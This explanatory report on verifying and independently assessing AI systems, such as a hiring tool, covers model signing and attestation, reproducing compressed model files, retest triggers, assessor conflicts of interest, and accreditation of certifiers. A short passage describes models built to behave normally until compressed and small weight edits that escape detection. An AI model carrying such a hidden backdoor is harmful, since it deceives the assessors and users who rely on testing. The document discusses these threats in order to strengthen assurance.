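An assessor could use the same method, because CoSAI allows other parties to add signed claims about a model. The assessor would sign a statement containing the manifest's hash and the test results, and the employer's software could then check automatically that the report belongs to the model it is about to load. For the hiring tool, the manifest would also have to cover the scoring software, the settings and the instructions, because a check that covered only the model would miss the new sentence about career progression. Spoczynski and Melara warn that current attestation systems cannot attest to a combination of models, add-on weights and prompt templates while still letting someone check each part efficiently.

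If the integrator rents the model, as in the original case, it has no file to hash and must rely on the developer's version label. Sharif has submitted an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that proposes signing every output together with the model version and configuration that produced it. The task force has not adopted the draft.

### Recording how a model was made

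A signature on a finished model does not show how the signer produced it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes recording each step. If a cloud company fine-tunes the model for the integrator, Atlas hashes the original model and the training data, runs the training in a trusted execution environment, and hashes the new model. The environment then signs a record of the step. Each record also contains the hash of the previous step's record, so nobody can remove or reorder steps without being detected. A public log stores the records.

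Someone checking the model later confirms that the expected companies signed the records, that the hashes match, and that the right software ran at each stage. If the training data turned out to favour men, the integrator could trace which models it had trained on that data. But Atlas would record training on biased data in the same way as training on good data.

In preliminary tests that fine-tuned two kinds of language model, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The design assumes that the log's operator and the people checking the records are honest and that the hardware has no known flaws. It does not cover physical attacks on the chips. Spoczynski and colleagues work at Intel, whose chips the prototype used. They acknowledge that attestation is still difficult to support on graphics chips, which developers use to train most large models.

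### Signed test results and their two roots of trust

Laminator (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, *LAMINATOR*, 2024) produces signed statements about what a model does in a test, so that a company can prove a result without handing over its model or data. A measuring program runs in a trusted execution environment, hashes the model and the test data, and calculates the result. The chip then signs the result together with both hashes and the program's identity.

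One measure in the paper is the gap between two groups' rejection rates:

gap = |P(rejected, given a man) − P(rejected, given a woman)|.

In the assessor's group test, 70% of the artificial men and 74% of the artificial women fell below the cut-off, so the gap would be |0.70 − 0.74| = 0.04. An employer could verify that this program produced 0.04 for this model on this test set, even if the integrator ran the test itself.

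To accept the result, the employer has to trust both the chip maker, whose key authenticates the chip's signature, and a certifier, who vouches for things the chip cannot compute, such as where the test data came from and whether they suit the purpose. These are separate roots of trust. If someone extracts a chip's key, they can sign invented results. If the certifier approves a test set made up of office jobs, the chip will sign a correct number that is of little use to a warehouse employer. Someone must also vouch that the program measures what its name suggests. In the prototype, the researchers wrote that approval directly into the checking software.

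| What the chip vouched for | Added time |
|---|---|
| The mix of groups in a dataset | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training a model on stated data | At most 0.32% |
| Accuracy on a test set | At most 0.35% |
| A single output | 39% to 3,955% |

The last figure is so high because the smallest model took under a millisecond to produce an output, while attestation took about 30 milliseconds. For two thousand applications, attestation would take about a minute in total. If the chip attests a signing key once and the program signs each output with that key, the added time falls to between 17% and 117%. The low percentages also call for some caution because the largest model had about 15 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Duddu and colleagues also compared each task with the same task already running in a trusted execution environment, so the figures exclude the overhead of moving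 the work there.

### Why a valid signature did not settle what people run

Many people who run language models on their own computers use compressed copies. Quantisation, the usual method, stores each weight less precisely, for example in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer often makes the copy. The developer's signature covers the original weights, so a user of the copy needs another way to tell whether it came from those weights.

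One way to check whether a compressed copy came from the assessed model is to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) examined how often an outsider could do this, using the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything the paper's procedure required. The original weights and other source data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but GGUF has no field for the full computing environment in which a publisher made the copy, and none of the repositories recorded it.

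The environment matters because it can affect when a computer rounds numbers, which can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Compression software makes many choices that depend on such calculations, so two honest people can start with the same weights and produce different files.

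Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. They matched one using only the publisher's description. They matched seven, on the type of processor found in most PCs, after supplying the rounding setting and, where needed, the exact precision used for each part of the model. The eighth came from an older release of the software, and they could not reproduce it in any of the six environments they tried. The zero out of 198 therefore reflects poor records, and many of the files may well be reproducible. One software setting removed the rounding differences in most of their tests with no clear loss of quality, but it was still not the default in September.

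The publisher of a compressed copy could sign it to show who published it, but a dishonest publisher could also validly sign an altered copy. A checker also can't safely ignore small differences. In one experiment, Liu and Tsai made small edits to the numbers that represent a single word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks caught the change.

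Even an exact match would not rule out every attack. Other researchers have built models that behave normally until somebody compresses them. Compressing such a model honestly produces a harmful copy, and anyone who repeats the compression gets the same copy. An assessor who tested only the original would miss the problem.

A simpler remedy for the hiring tool is to test the compressed model that the employer will run, and to record its hash. The employer can then check that its copy matches without recreating anything. The employer would still want to know where the file came from, because a fairness test is unlikely to find behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

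### Genuine copies of a biased tool

Like a website's certificate, these checks establish only identity and origin. A tool that marks people down for career breaks can pass all of them. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

Signed claims about behaviour don't remove this limit. In CoSAI's account, the user first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, and can then believe the claim. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first decision. If somebody later discovers that the claim is false, the user can trust the signer less in future, but until then the user has no reason to do so. The signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim.

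### When to test again

Once a file comparison shows a change, someone has to decide whether the old findings still hold. Brundage and colleagues propose checking faster-changing things more often. An auditor might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor settings and user behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lose its status automatically if they no longer held. The proposal concerns the most advanced AI developers, but its parts also fit the hiring tool.

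An expiry date is the simplest of these to run, because nobody has to notice when the system changes, but it is crude. If the integrator releases a new version every month, a certificate that lasts a year will cover about twelve versions, and the assessor will have tested only one of them. Quarterly retests, as under AIUC-1, would still leave two in three releases untested.

Retesting after each important change fits the problem better, but someone has to report the change and decide that it is important. The integrator knows most about its updates and has a financial reason to call them minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger recertification. EU law has a similar difficulty with "substantial modification". The assessor could reduce the room for argument by sorting likely changes in advance:

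| Change | Would comparing files reveal it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New page design | Yes | Keep the bias results |
| New scoring instruction | Only if the manifest includes instructions | Repeat both tests and test what the instruction rewards |
| Compressed or fine-tuned model | Yes | Repeat both tests |
| Web search | Only if the manifest includes settings | Design a new test |
| Developer updates a rented model | No | Require notice by contract and repeat both tests |
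| Different kinds of applicants | No | Examine recent scores and shortlists |

Continuous assessment could catch some changes that nobody reports. The integrator might run the name test every week, with 1,000 fresh applications each time. If the tool never changed and the true rate of large shifts stayed at 0.6%, about 4% of the weekly tests would still exceed the 1% limit by chance, causing roughly two false alarms a year. Using the same applications every week would make the results steadier, but the integrator could then adjust the tool, even unintentionally, to do well on those applications.

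An employer that depends on a rented model can also run a cheaper check. It can keep fifty old applications, with permission and with personal details protected, and resubmit them each week. If the scores suddenly shift, something has probably changed, even if no one announced it. The check would not detect a change in the applicants. If the employer opens a warehouse in another city and starts receiving applications from people with foreign qualifications, every file and every repeated score could stay the same while the tool makes new mistakes. The first sign would probably appear in the employer's own shortlists.

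## What makes an assessor independent

Suppose the integrator chose the firm that wrote the November report on its hiring tool, agreed the scope with it and paid its fee, and the firm would like to assess version 5 as well. These facts weaken the premise that the assessor was honest, though they don't show that the report is wrong. The logistics company cannot settle its doubt about the assessor's honesty by reading the report more carefully.

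Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and report what they find, without undue influence. The influence could come from the developer, or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access they need. For an outside assessor, independence has at least six parts:

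- **Ownership and money:** whether the assessor or its staff gain when the company does well.
- **Future business:** whether a bad report could cost the assessor its next contract.
- **Choice of scope:** who decides which questions the assessment will answer.
- **Control of access:** whether the company can withhold evidence, or shut the assessor out next time.
- **Freedom to publish:** whether the assessor can release a result the company dislikes.
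- **Distance from the design:** whether the assessor is judging its own work.

Scope is easy to overlook because a report can be accurate in every sentence even if its scope was badly chosen. If the integrator suspected a problem with career breaks and asked only for tests on names and sex, the assessor could do flawless work and still miss the problem.

A standard called AEF-1 covers much of this list. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published it in December 2025 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires that assessors have at least open-ended use of the model, enough time and computing power, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that it forbids payment that depends on the findings and requires assessors to disclose conflicts such as financial dependence.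 They don't think a fixed fee is enough, since an assessor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable result.

### Four hard cases

A non-profit that tests new models before release depends on developers for access, even if it owns no shares and charges no fees. Brundage and colleagues warn that such assessors may face implicit pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardise their access. This pressure can exist without any threat from the developer, and rules about fees would not remove it.

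SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published its own rules for this situation. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes accepts no money, and it discloses which. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. These rules protect the report on the current model, but they can't guarantee SecureBio access to the next one. That would require a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw after an unfavourable report.

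A consultancy has a different problem if it designed the controls it now reviews. Suppose it wrote the integrator's bias tests and forgot to cover career breaks. To report the gap, it would have to criticise work it has already sold. It may also miss the gap again for the same reason it missed it the first time. A different team would be less likely to repeat the oversight, but it would still work for a firm that wants to keep the client.

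An assessor's staff may also own shares in the developer. An engineer with $500,000 of shares would lose $10,000 if a damaging report lowered the price by 2%. When assessing the hiring tool, the engineer might report its faults but blame the integrator's instructions when the real cause was the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. They don't exclude all shareholders, because many of the people who understand these models hold shares in the companies that make them. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

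Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, favour a stricter rule that bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own part of it. The paper is about independent verification organisations (IVOs), the name used in recent US laws and proposals for private bodies that a public authority recognises as fit to verify AI systems.

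A government institute doesn't need fees or repeat business from developers, but its budget comes from politicians, who may want a domestic AI company to succeed or a foreign one to look bad. It may also depend on developers' cooperation to see models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, governments seldom report publicly on their assessments, and the UK's AI Security Institute stands out for how much it shares. A government institute may be independent of developers but not of its government, so people who distrust that government have little reason to trust its assessments.

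### The argument against letting the client choose and pay

Critics of the usual arrangement, in which a company hires its own assessor, often say only that it creates a conflict of interest. The full argument has five premises:

1. The client chooses the assessor and can choose another one next time.
2. The client gains more from a favourable report than from an accurate one.
3. The client can tell, at least roughly, which assessors are lenient.
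4. The people who rely on the report cannot tell.
5. An assessor expects leniency to bring in more than it would lose if somebody exposed it.

If all five hold, lenient assessors win clients, strict ones lose them, and reports become too favourable. This can happen without anyone lying, because if assessors honestly differ in how strict they are, clients' choices will cause most of the bias.

The first premise describes AI well at present. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations of the leading developers mostly happen when a developer invites or hires the evaluator, and that the developer controls the terms either way. The second premise is usually true of reports meant for customers, but a company that wants to find faults before release has good reason to hire a strict tester. The integrator might sensibly hire one firm to find faults for its engineers to fix and another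 to write the report it shows customers.

The third and fourth premises held for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and Kalkar and colleagues report that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors saw only the rating they were given. Employers who compare hiring tools are in a similar position, because each report has its own scope and few include enough detail to show how thorough the assessor was.

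The fifth premise is a matter of arithmetic. Say a strict report would lose the assessor a client worth $50,000 a year for five years, or $250,000 in all, while exposure as a soft touch would cost it $5 million. Leniency then pays if the chance of exposure is below

250,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 5%.

These figures are invented, but the chance may well be lower for a hiring tool, since the people it harms see only a rejection.

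In this argument, the client's choice of assessor does more harm than its payment. If somebody else picked the assessor, the first premise would fail even if the client still paid. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

Defenders of the usual arrangement mostly dispute the fifth premise. They expect an assessor to protect its reputation because it has nothing else to sell. The standard counterexample is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm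 as a whole had far more to lose than to gain. But the partners and local office that handled Enron had much more at stake in keeping the client.

One scandal cannot show how often this happens. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the argument, but other differences between the agencies might explain some of the pattern. Duflo and colleagues also ran their own experiment.

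### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules included safeguards that limited each team to fifteen plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to decertify auditors who filed false reports.

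The system worked badly anyway. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred from this gap that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

Their study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 plants into a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

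- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

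Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while 59% of back-check readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there.

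| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Excess of reported passes over back-check passes, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same firm's work under both systems, so it was not simply the result of better auditors moving into the reformed one. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most.

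The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford to take the measurements. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence did not come from randomization.

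### How far Gujarat resembles AI

In both cases, a company picks and pays its assessor, and buyers should be suspicious of a report priced below the cost of the assessment work. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and there are specific reasons to be careful about applying them here.

Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants and standard ways to measure them, so a second team could show that a reading was wrong. Parts of an AI assessment can be checked the same way. Another firm could rerun the name test on version 4.2 with the same 1,000 applications and see whether six scores still moved by more than two points. But rerunning that test would not reveal that the assessor should have looked at career breaks. The Gujarat experiment mainly addressed false readings. Assigning assessors at random would not correct a narrow scope unless someone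 other than the client also set the scope.

The pollution board could also act on what it learned, and in the year before the study it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on a hiring tool changes much less if employers never read it and no authority can act on it. Access also matters, because a developer can decide how much of a model an assessor sees, whereas a pollution auditor with a sampling kit can interpret a reading without the factory's permission.

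Finally, between 34 and 42 audit firms worked on the Gujarat plants each year, whereas few organisations can test a leading model for biological risks. Assigning those tests at random would mean either picking much the same organisations each time or picking an unqualified one. Random assignment would suit recruitment software better, because its tests are more standard and cheaper, and many firms could learn to run them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for reforming assessments of ordinary products than assessments of the most advanced models.

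### Comparing the remedies

Each common remedy weakens a different part of the argument against client choice:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers learn about the conflict | The conflict |
| A limit on income from one client | Losing one client hurts less | Clients still choose, and staff may depend on one client |
| A ban on consulting for the same client | The assessor has less to sell and no designs of its own to defend | Repeat assessments |
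| Rotation | No client is permanent | The client picks the replacement |
| A pooled fund | The client no longer pays directly | Whoever runs the fund has power over assessors |
| Assignment by a third party | The client no longer chooses | Access and scope, unless the rules cover them |

Disclosure is the least demanding safeguard. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum information evaluators should report. Disclosure helps a reader who can turn to another assessor. The logistics company has only one report, so if that report disclosed a conflict, the company would know to be wary but not how wary to be.

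Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An assessor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and ten to bring each down to 10%. There may not be that many developers of the most advanced models, so they suggest that AI might need a higher threshold, or that assessors could take other kinds of work. An assessor of hiring tools could meet the usual limits much more easily. Andersen as a whole firm would have met either limit, which suggests applying the limit to offices or teams too.

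After Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. By the same logic, Kalkar and colleagues would stop IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. The integrator would then have to pay a second firm to fix what the first one found. That cost is real, but it is probably a smaller problem than letting the assessor profit from both the evaluation and the repairs.

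Rotation looks weak by itself. Gujarat already required it, but a factory that had to change auditors after three years could choose another lenient one. Rotation also discards knowledge, which is a serious loss when an assessor has spent months learning how a system works. Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an assessor and a company it assesses. They address the risk that someone assessing a developer will go easy on it because they hope to work there next year.

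The larger reforms stop the client from paying or choosing its own assessor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pool money in a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first capital. This would make small assessors less dependent on any one company, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body, and contributors to a voluntary fund can stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is only partly protected from that risk. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so the company can't easily punish it for a particular ruling, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

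Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make companies pay and an independent administrator to spend the money. If the hiring tool came under such a scheme, it would work roughly like this:

1. The integrator pays a fee in advance, based on the expected work.
2. Approved assessors submit plans that state the question, the version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee rules out plans that lack the necessary expertise or security, and only then compares prices.
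4. The integrator may object that an assessor has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick one.
5. The fund pays as the assessor completes each stage. It pays the same for a good result as for a bad one, and nothing extra for finding more faults.

The plan also sets money aside for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original assessor can veto. These resemble Gujarat's back-checks, and Duflo and colleagues' reasoning suggests they would be worth keeping even if a legislature dropped other parts of the plan. The committee departs further from Gujarat's approach. It can match an assessor's skills to the job, which a random draw cannot, but people can lobby it. Several of the bodies the plan needs do not exist yet.

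Insurers could also pay, because an insurer that covers the tool loses money if an assessor understates the risk. Brundage and colleagues consider this promising but recommend no single payment model, since little evidence exists on how the alternatives perform. In January 2026 they called for progress on the alternatives by the end of the year.

### What strict separation costs

The main argument for tolerating some dependence is that very few people can do this work. Miles Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that organisations dedicated to testing the most advanced models for safety employed only a few hundred full-time specialists. Many others who understand the models work for developers, or recently did. Brundage, for example, heads AVERI, the auditing organisation that published *Frontier AI Auditing*, and previously led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI,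 according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Barring everyone with such a history would exclude much of the relevant knowledge.

Developers know things that outsiders cannot easily work out, such as which settings bring out a model's full ability. An assessor who keeps too much distance from the developer may run a poor test and wrongly report that a dangerous model is harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accordingly treats outside assessment as a complement to developers' internal teams.

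Suppose an assessor close to the developer finds 70% of the serious faults and reports 90% of those it finds, or 63% of the total (0.7 × 0.9). A strictly separate assessor finds only 40% but reports them all. The public learns more from the first assessor, and would do so as long as it reported more than about 57% of what it found (0.4 ÷ 0.7). But outsiders can't observe that share, so they can't tell whether an assessor reports 90% of its findings or 30%. Safeguards for independence are partly a way to find out.

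Closeness to developers can also lead assessors to find fewer problems. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and schools of thought about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Two honest assessors from the same circles may miss the same problems, like the two who both tested the hiring tool by swapping names.

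One compromise, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is for a recent employee of the developer to work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task while someone without that tie leads the audit. They acknowledge that the subcontractor might still control the audit through the leader. Requiring the leader to sign the findings could help, as it has in financial auditing.

Technical tools can also remove some forms of developer control. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to Google DeepMind staff. Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from preparing for the next test, but the developer could still decline to take part.

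Developers are starting to work more closely with assessors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic then made an agreement with the consultancy Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that there were already tensions over publishing the findings. If these evaluators can examine almost anything but need permission to report it, the developer will learn a great deal from their work, but very little of it may reach anyone else.

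### Who has the means to be independent

An assessor can be free of every conflict so far and still be unable to run a test. Adan and colleagues treat this as a failure of independence as well as a shortage of resources. On their account, independent evaluation requires freedom of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep doing so. Their framework, called PAAI, examines four things:

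- Power, meaning who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority), and who controls the computers, data, money and model access (infrastructure authority).
- Access, meaning the terms and duration on which evaluators can use those resources.
- Adequacy, meaning whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is about.
- Independence, meaning whether evaluators can choose targets, publish, and carry on without a supplier's approval.

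Adan and colleagues assessed the independence of twelve AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. In several, African researchers designed the evaluation but relied on free computing credits from technology companies. Among these, AfroBench used credits from two providers to cover 64 African languages, and IrokoBench pieced together resources from five short-term sources. Adan and colleagues rated both as only partly independent because the resources could run out or a provider could withdraw them.

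Only two projects reached a high rating. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about twenty hours of computing on advanced chips, and a South African team studying sentiment in African languages used its institution's own hardware with some rented capacity. Neither needed a huge budget, but both controlled the design of their project and the means of carrying it out.

That pattern is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. It is more informative that no project with design authority alone received more than a partial rating. All twelve projects also had time-limited resources, which makes it hard to retest a model after its developer updates it.

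The paper examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes to see whether African poverty alone explained this. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute annotated answers in Kiswahili in one exercise and built new tests for fraud and phishing in the next, but the published records never show it running a model. They never show Canada's institute running one either, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. In the last exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring.

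Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, so some roles may have existed without being recorded, and Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. The twelve projects happened to be well documented and are not a representative sample. Their criticism of AEF-1 still deserves attention. Organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure wrote most of the standard. It could apply to eight projects with an African evaluator, and none of them documented meeting all its conditions, though Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

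The same gap could appear around the hiring tool. A trade union that suspects the tool penalizes career breaks has no financial tie to the integrator and good reason to publish what it finds. It could design a good test in an afternoon, but it would need an account to run the test, and the integrator could refuse to sell it one or close the account after the first bad result. The logistics company already has an account, so it could run the union's test itself or ask in its next contract for the right to let outsiders run it.

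## Who checks the assessors

A trade union with its own account and no ties to the integrator could still run a bad test. It might use too few applications, or compare men who applied for office jobs with women who applied for warehouse work. The logistics company might not notice, because judging an assessor takes much of the skill that the company was trying to buy. The company could ask somebody else to check the assessor. But if assessors need checking because they can be careless or biased, the people who check them need checking for the same reason, and so on up the chain.

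A series of checks cannot go on forever. It must either end with an unchecked party or loop so that the people at the top check one another. The accreditation system uses a loop, then ends with an unchecked party.

### From a certificate up to the state

Suppose the integrator holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the way it manages its AI work. An employer who wanted to know why the certificate deserves belief could follow it upwards:

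1. A certification body audited the integrator and issued the certificate.
2. A national accreditation body assessed the certification body and accredited it to certify against this standard.
3. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluated the national one. Their team read its files and watched its assessors at work. Bodies that pass this peer evaluation can join an agreement to accept one another's accreditations.
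4. A government recognised the national body. EU law tells each member state to appoint a single accreditation body and monitor it, and the UK government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

Each party sees only a sample of the work below it. If the certification body audits 200 companies a year and the accreditation body watches three of those audits, the chance that it watched the integrator's audit is 1.5%. Checks higher in the chain therefore mostly give evidence of how the certification body usually behaves.

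Peer evaluation depends on candour between colleagues. An accreditation body that criticises another harshly may later be evaluated by a team that includes someone from that body, so it has a reason to be gentle. It also has a reason to be strict, because a lax member devalues an agreement that all the others have signed. An employer has no good way to tell which reason is stronger. The peers also work from the same international standards, so if those standards are wrong about what makes a good auditor of AI, every accreditation body can pass its evaluation while making the same mistake.

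Government recognition of an accreditation body adds political accountability more than expertise. The official who appoints the body doesn't have to know anything about AI, but can replace it, and voters can replace the government. In the US, several private accreditation bodies compete, and trust at the top of the chain depends more on their reputations.

The integrator pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body, so the argument against letting clients choose and pay their assessors could also apply to accreditation bodies. The argument is stronger where accreditation bodies compete than in a country with only one, where a certifier that dislikes a strict decision can't easily take its business elsewhere.

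### What a certifier has to show

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to UKAS, accreditation to it confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. The standard covers any subject, from food safety to information security, and much of it consists of rules about who may do what and when.

A certifier may not sell advice on building management systems of the kind it certifies. Someone who took no part in the audit must decide whether to certify. The first audit has two stages: the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. They return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the certifier renews the certificate every three years after a fuller one. The certifier must also handle complaints and appeals.

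An auditor with ten years' experience of food factories could follow all of this and never ask whether the integrator retests its tool when the underlying model changes. ISO/IEC 42006, added for certifiers of AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025), addresses that problem. It sets general and specific requirements for technical competence and covers how people demonstrate their knowledge and experience. It also covers the use of outside technical experts, which matters if a certifier's own staff can't judge a bias test. A separate clause covers conflicts of interest.

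Nearly half of the standard's 31 pages concern audit time. Five pages set binding rules for determining it, and nine more give example calculations. Audit time matters because the easiest way for a certifier to undercut a rival is to send fewer people for fewer days. If a proper audit of the integrator takes eight days at $1,500 a day, it costs $12,000. A competitor that allows only three days can charge $4,500, and the two certificates may look equally good to the integrator's customers. A minimum audit time makes this undercutting harder, and an accreditation body can check it easily, but it doesn't ensure that the auditor asks the right questions.

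### How the first accreditations worked

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the country's accreditation body, started a pilot before either AI standard was finished. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* describes its two tracks. In one, SCC assessed an organisation's management system against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. In the other, it reviewed individual AI products and services, following the approach of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products.

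Running both tracks let SCC examine how a company's controls connect to evidence about its products. For the hiring tool, an auditor would start with the integrator's rule that staff test every release for bias, then ask to see the test of version 4.2. The pilot showed that companies need a list of the AI they use, records of where their data came from, and a disciplined way to handle changes and the risks of rented models. SCC tightened its expectations about evidence and clarified what auditors need to know.

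SCC then accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. Elias Rafoul, SCC's vice-president for accreditation services, said the pilot had provided enough evidence to set expectations without waiting for the final text. Starting with the draft was reasonable, though it meant the first accreditation rested on requirements that could still change. SCC has since begun moving MHM to the published edition.

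In the UK, UKAS formed a technical advisory committee to define good certification in this field, and contracted specialists. By September 2025, UKAS was watching certifiers' audits in the UK, the US, China and India. It had seven certifiers close to accreditation and twelve more in a second group.

An accreditation of this kind usually goes through these steps:

1. **Document review.** The accreditation body reads the certifier's procedures, its rules on conflicts of interest and its records of auditors' competence. It might ask how the certifier decided that a particular auditor knows enough about machine learning.
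2. **Witnessed audits.** Its assessors go with the certifier's auditors to a real client and watch. They can see whether an auditor asks for the bias test records or accepts a manager's word that they exist.
3. **Decision.** The certifier corrects the faults found, and the accreditation body decides whether to accredit it and for what.
4. **Surveillance.** The accreditation body returns at intervals, reads more files and watches more audits. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

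BSI, the British standards and certification company, was the first to complete the UK process. UKAS examined BSI's technical capability and management systems in detail during and after the pilot, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). BSI announced its accreditation in November 2025 (BSI, 2025).

Witnessed audits are probably the most informative step, because a certifier may not follow its own written procedures. But the certifier usually knows that the assessors are coming and can send its best auditors. As in Gujarat's back-checks, an accreditation body could send a second team to a company that a certifier had just audited and compare the two teams' findings.

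Several certifiers now hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, including BSI, LRQA and ISOQAR, all accredited by UKAS. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. BSI also has accreditation from the Dutch body RvA and, since March 2026, from the American body ANAB. BSI (2026) says no other certifier had all three. The three accreditation bodies work from the same standards, so their checks are not fully independent, although they have probably watched different audits. The American accreditation may help most with American customers who don't know UKAS.

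Unaccredited certifiers can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates too. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warned about their cheap offers, because nobody has independently checked these certifiers' competence or impartiality. Costa's firm competes with them, but the warning is fair. Customers can look for accredited certifiers through UKAS's CertCheck service.

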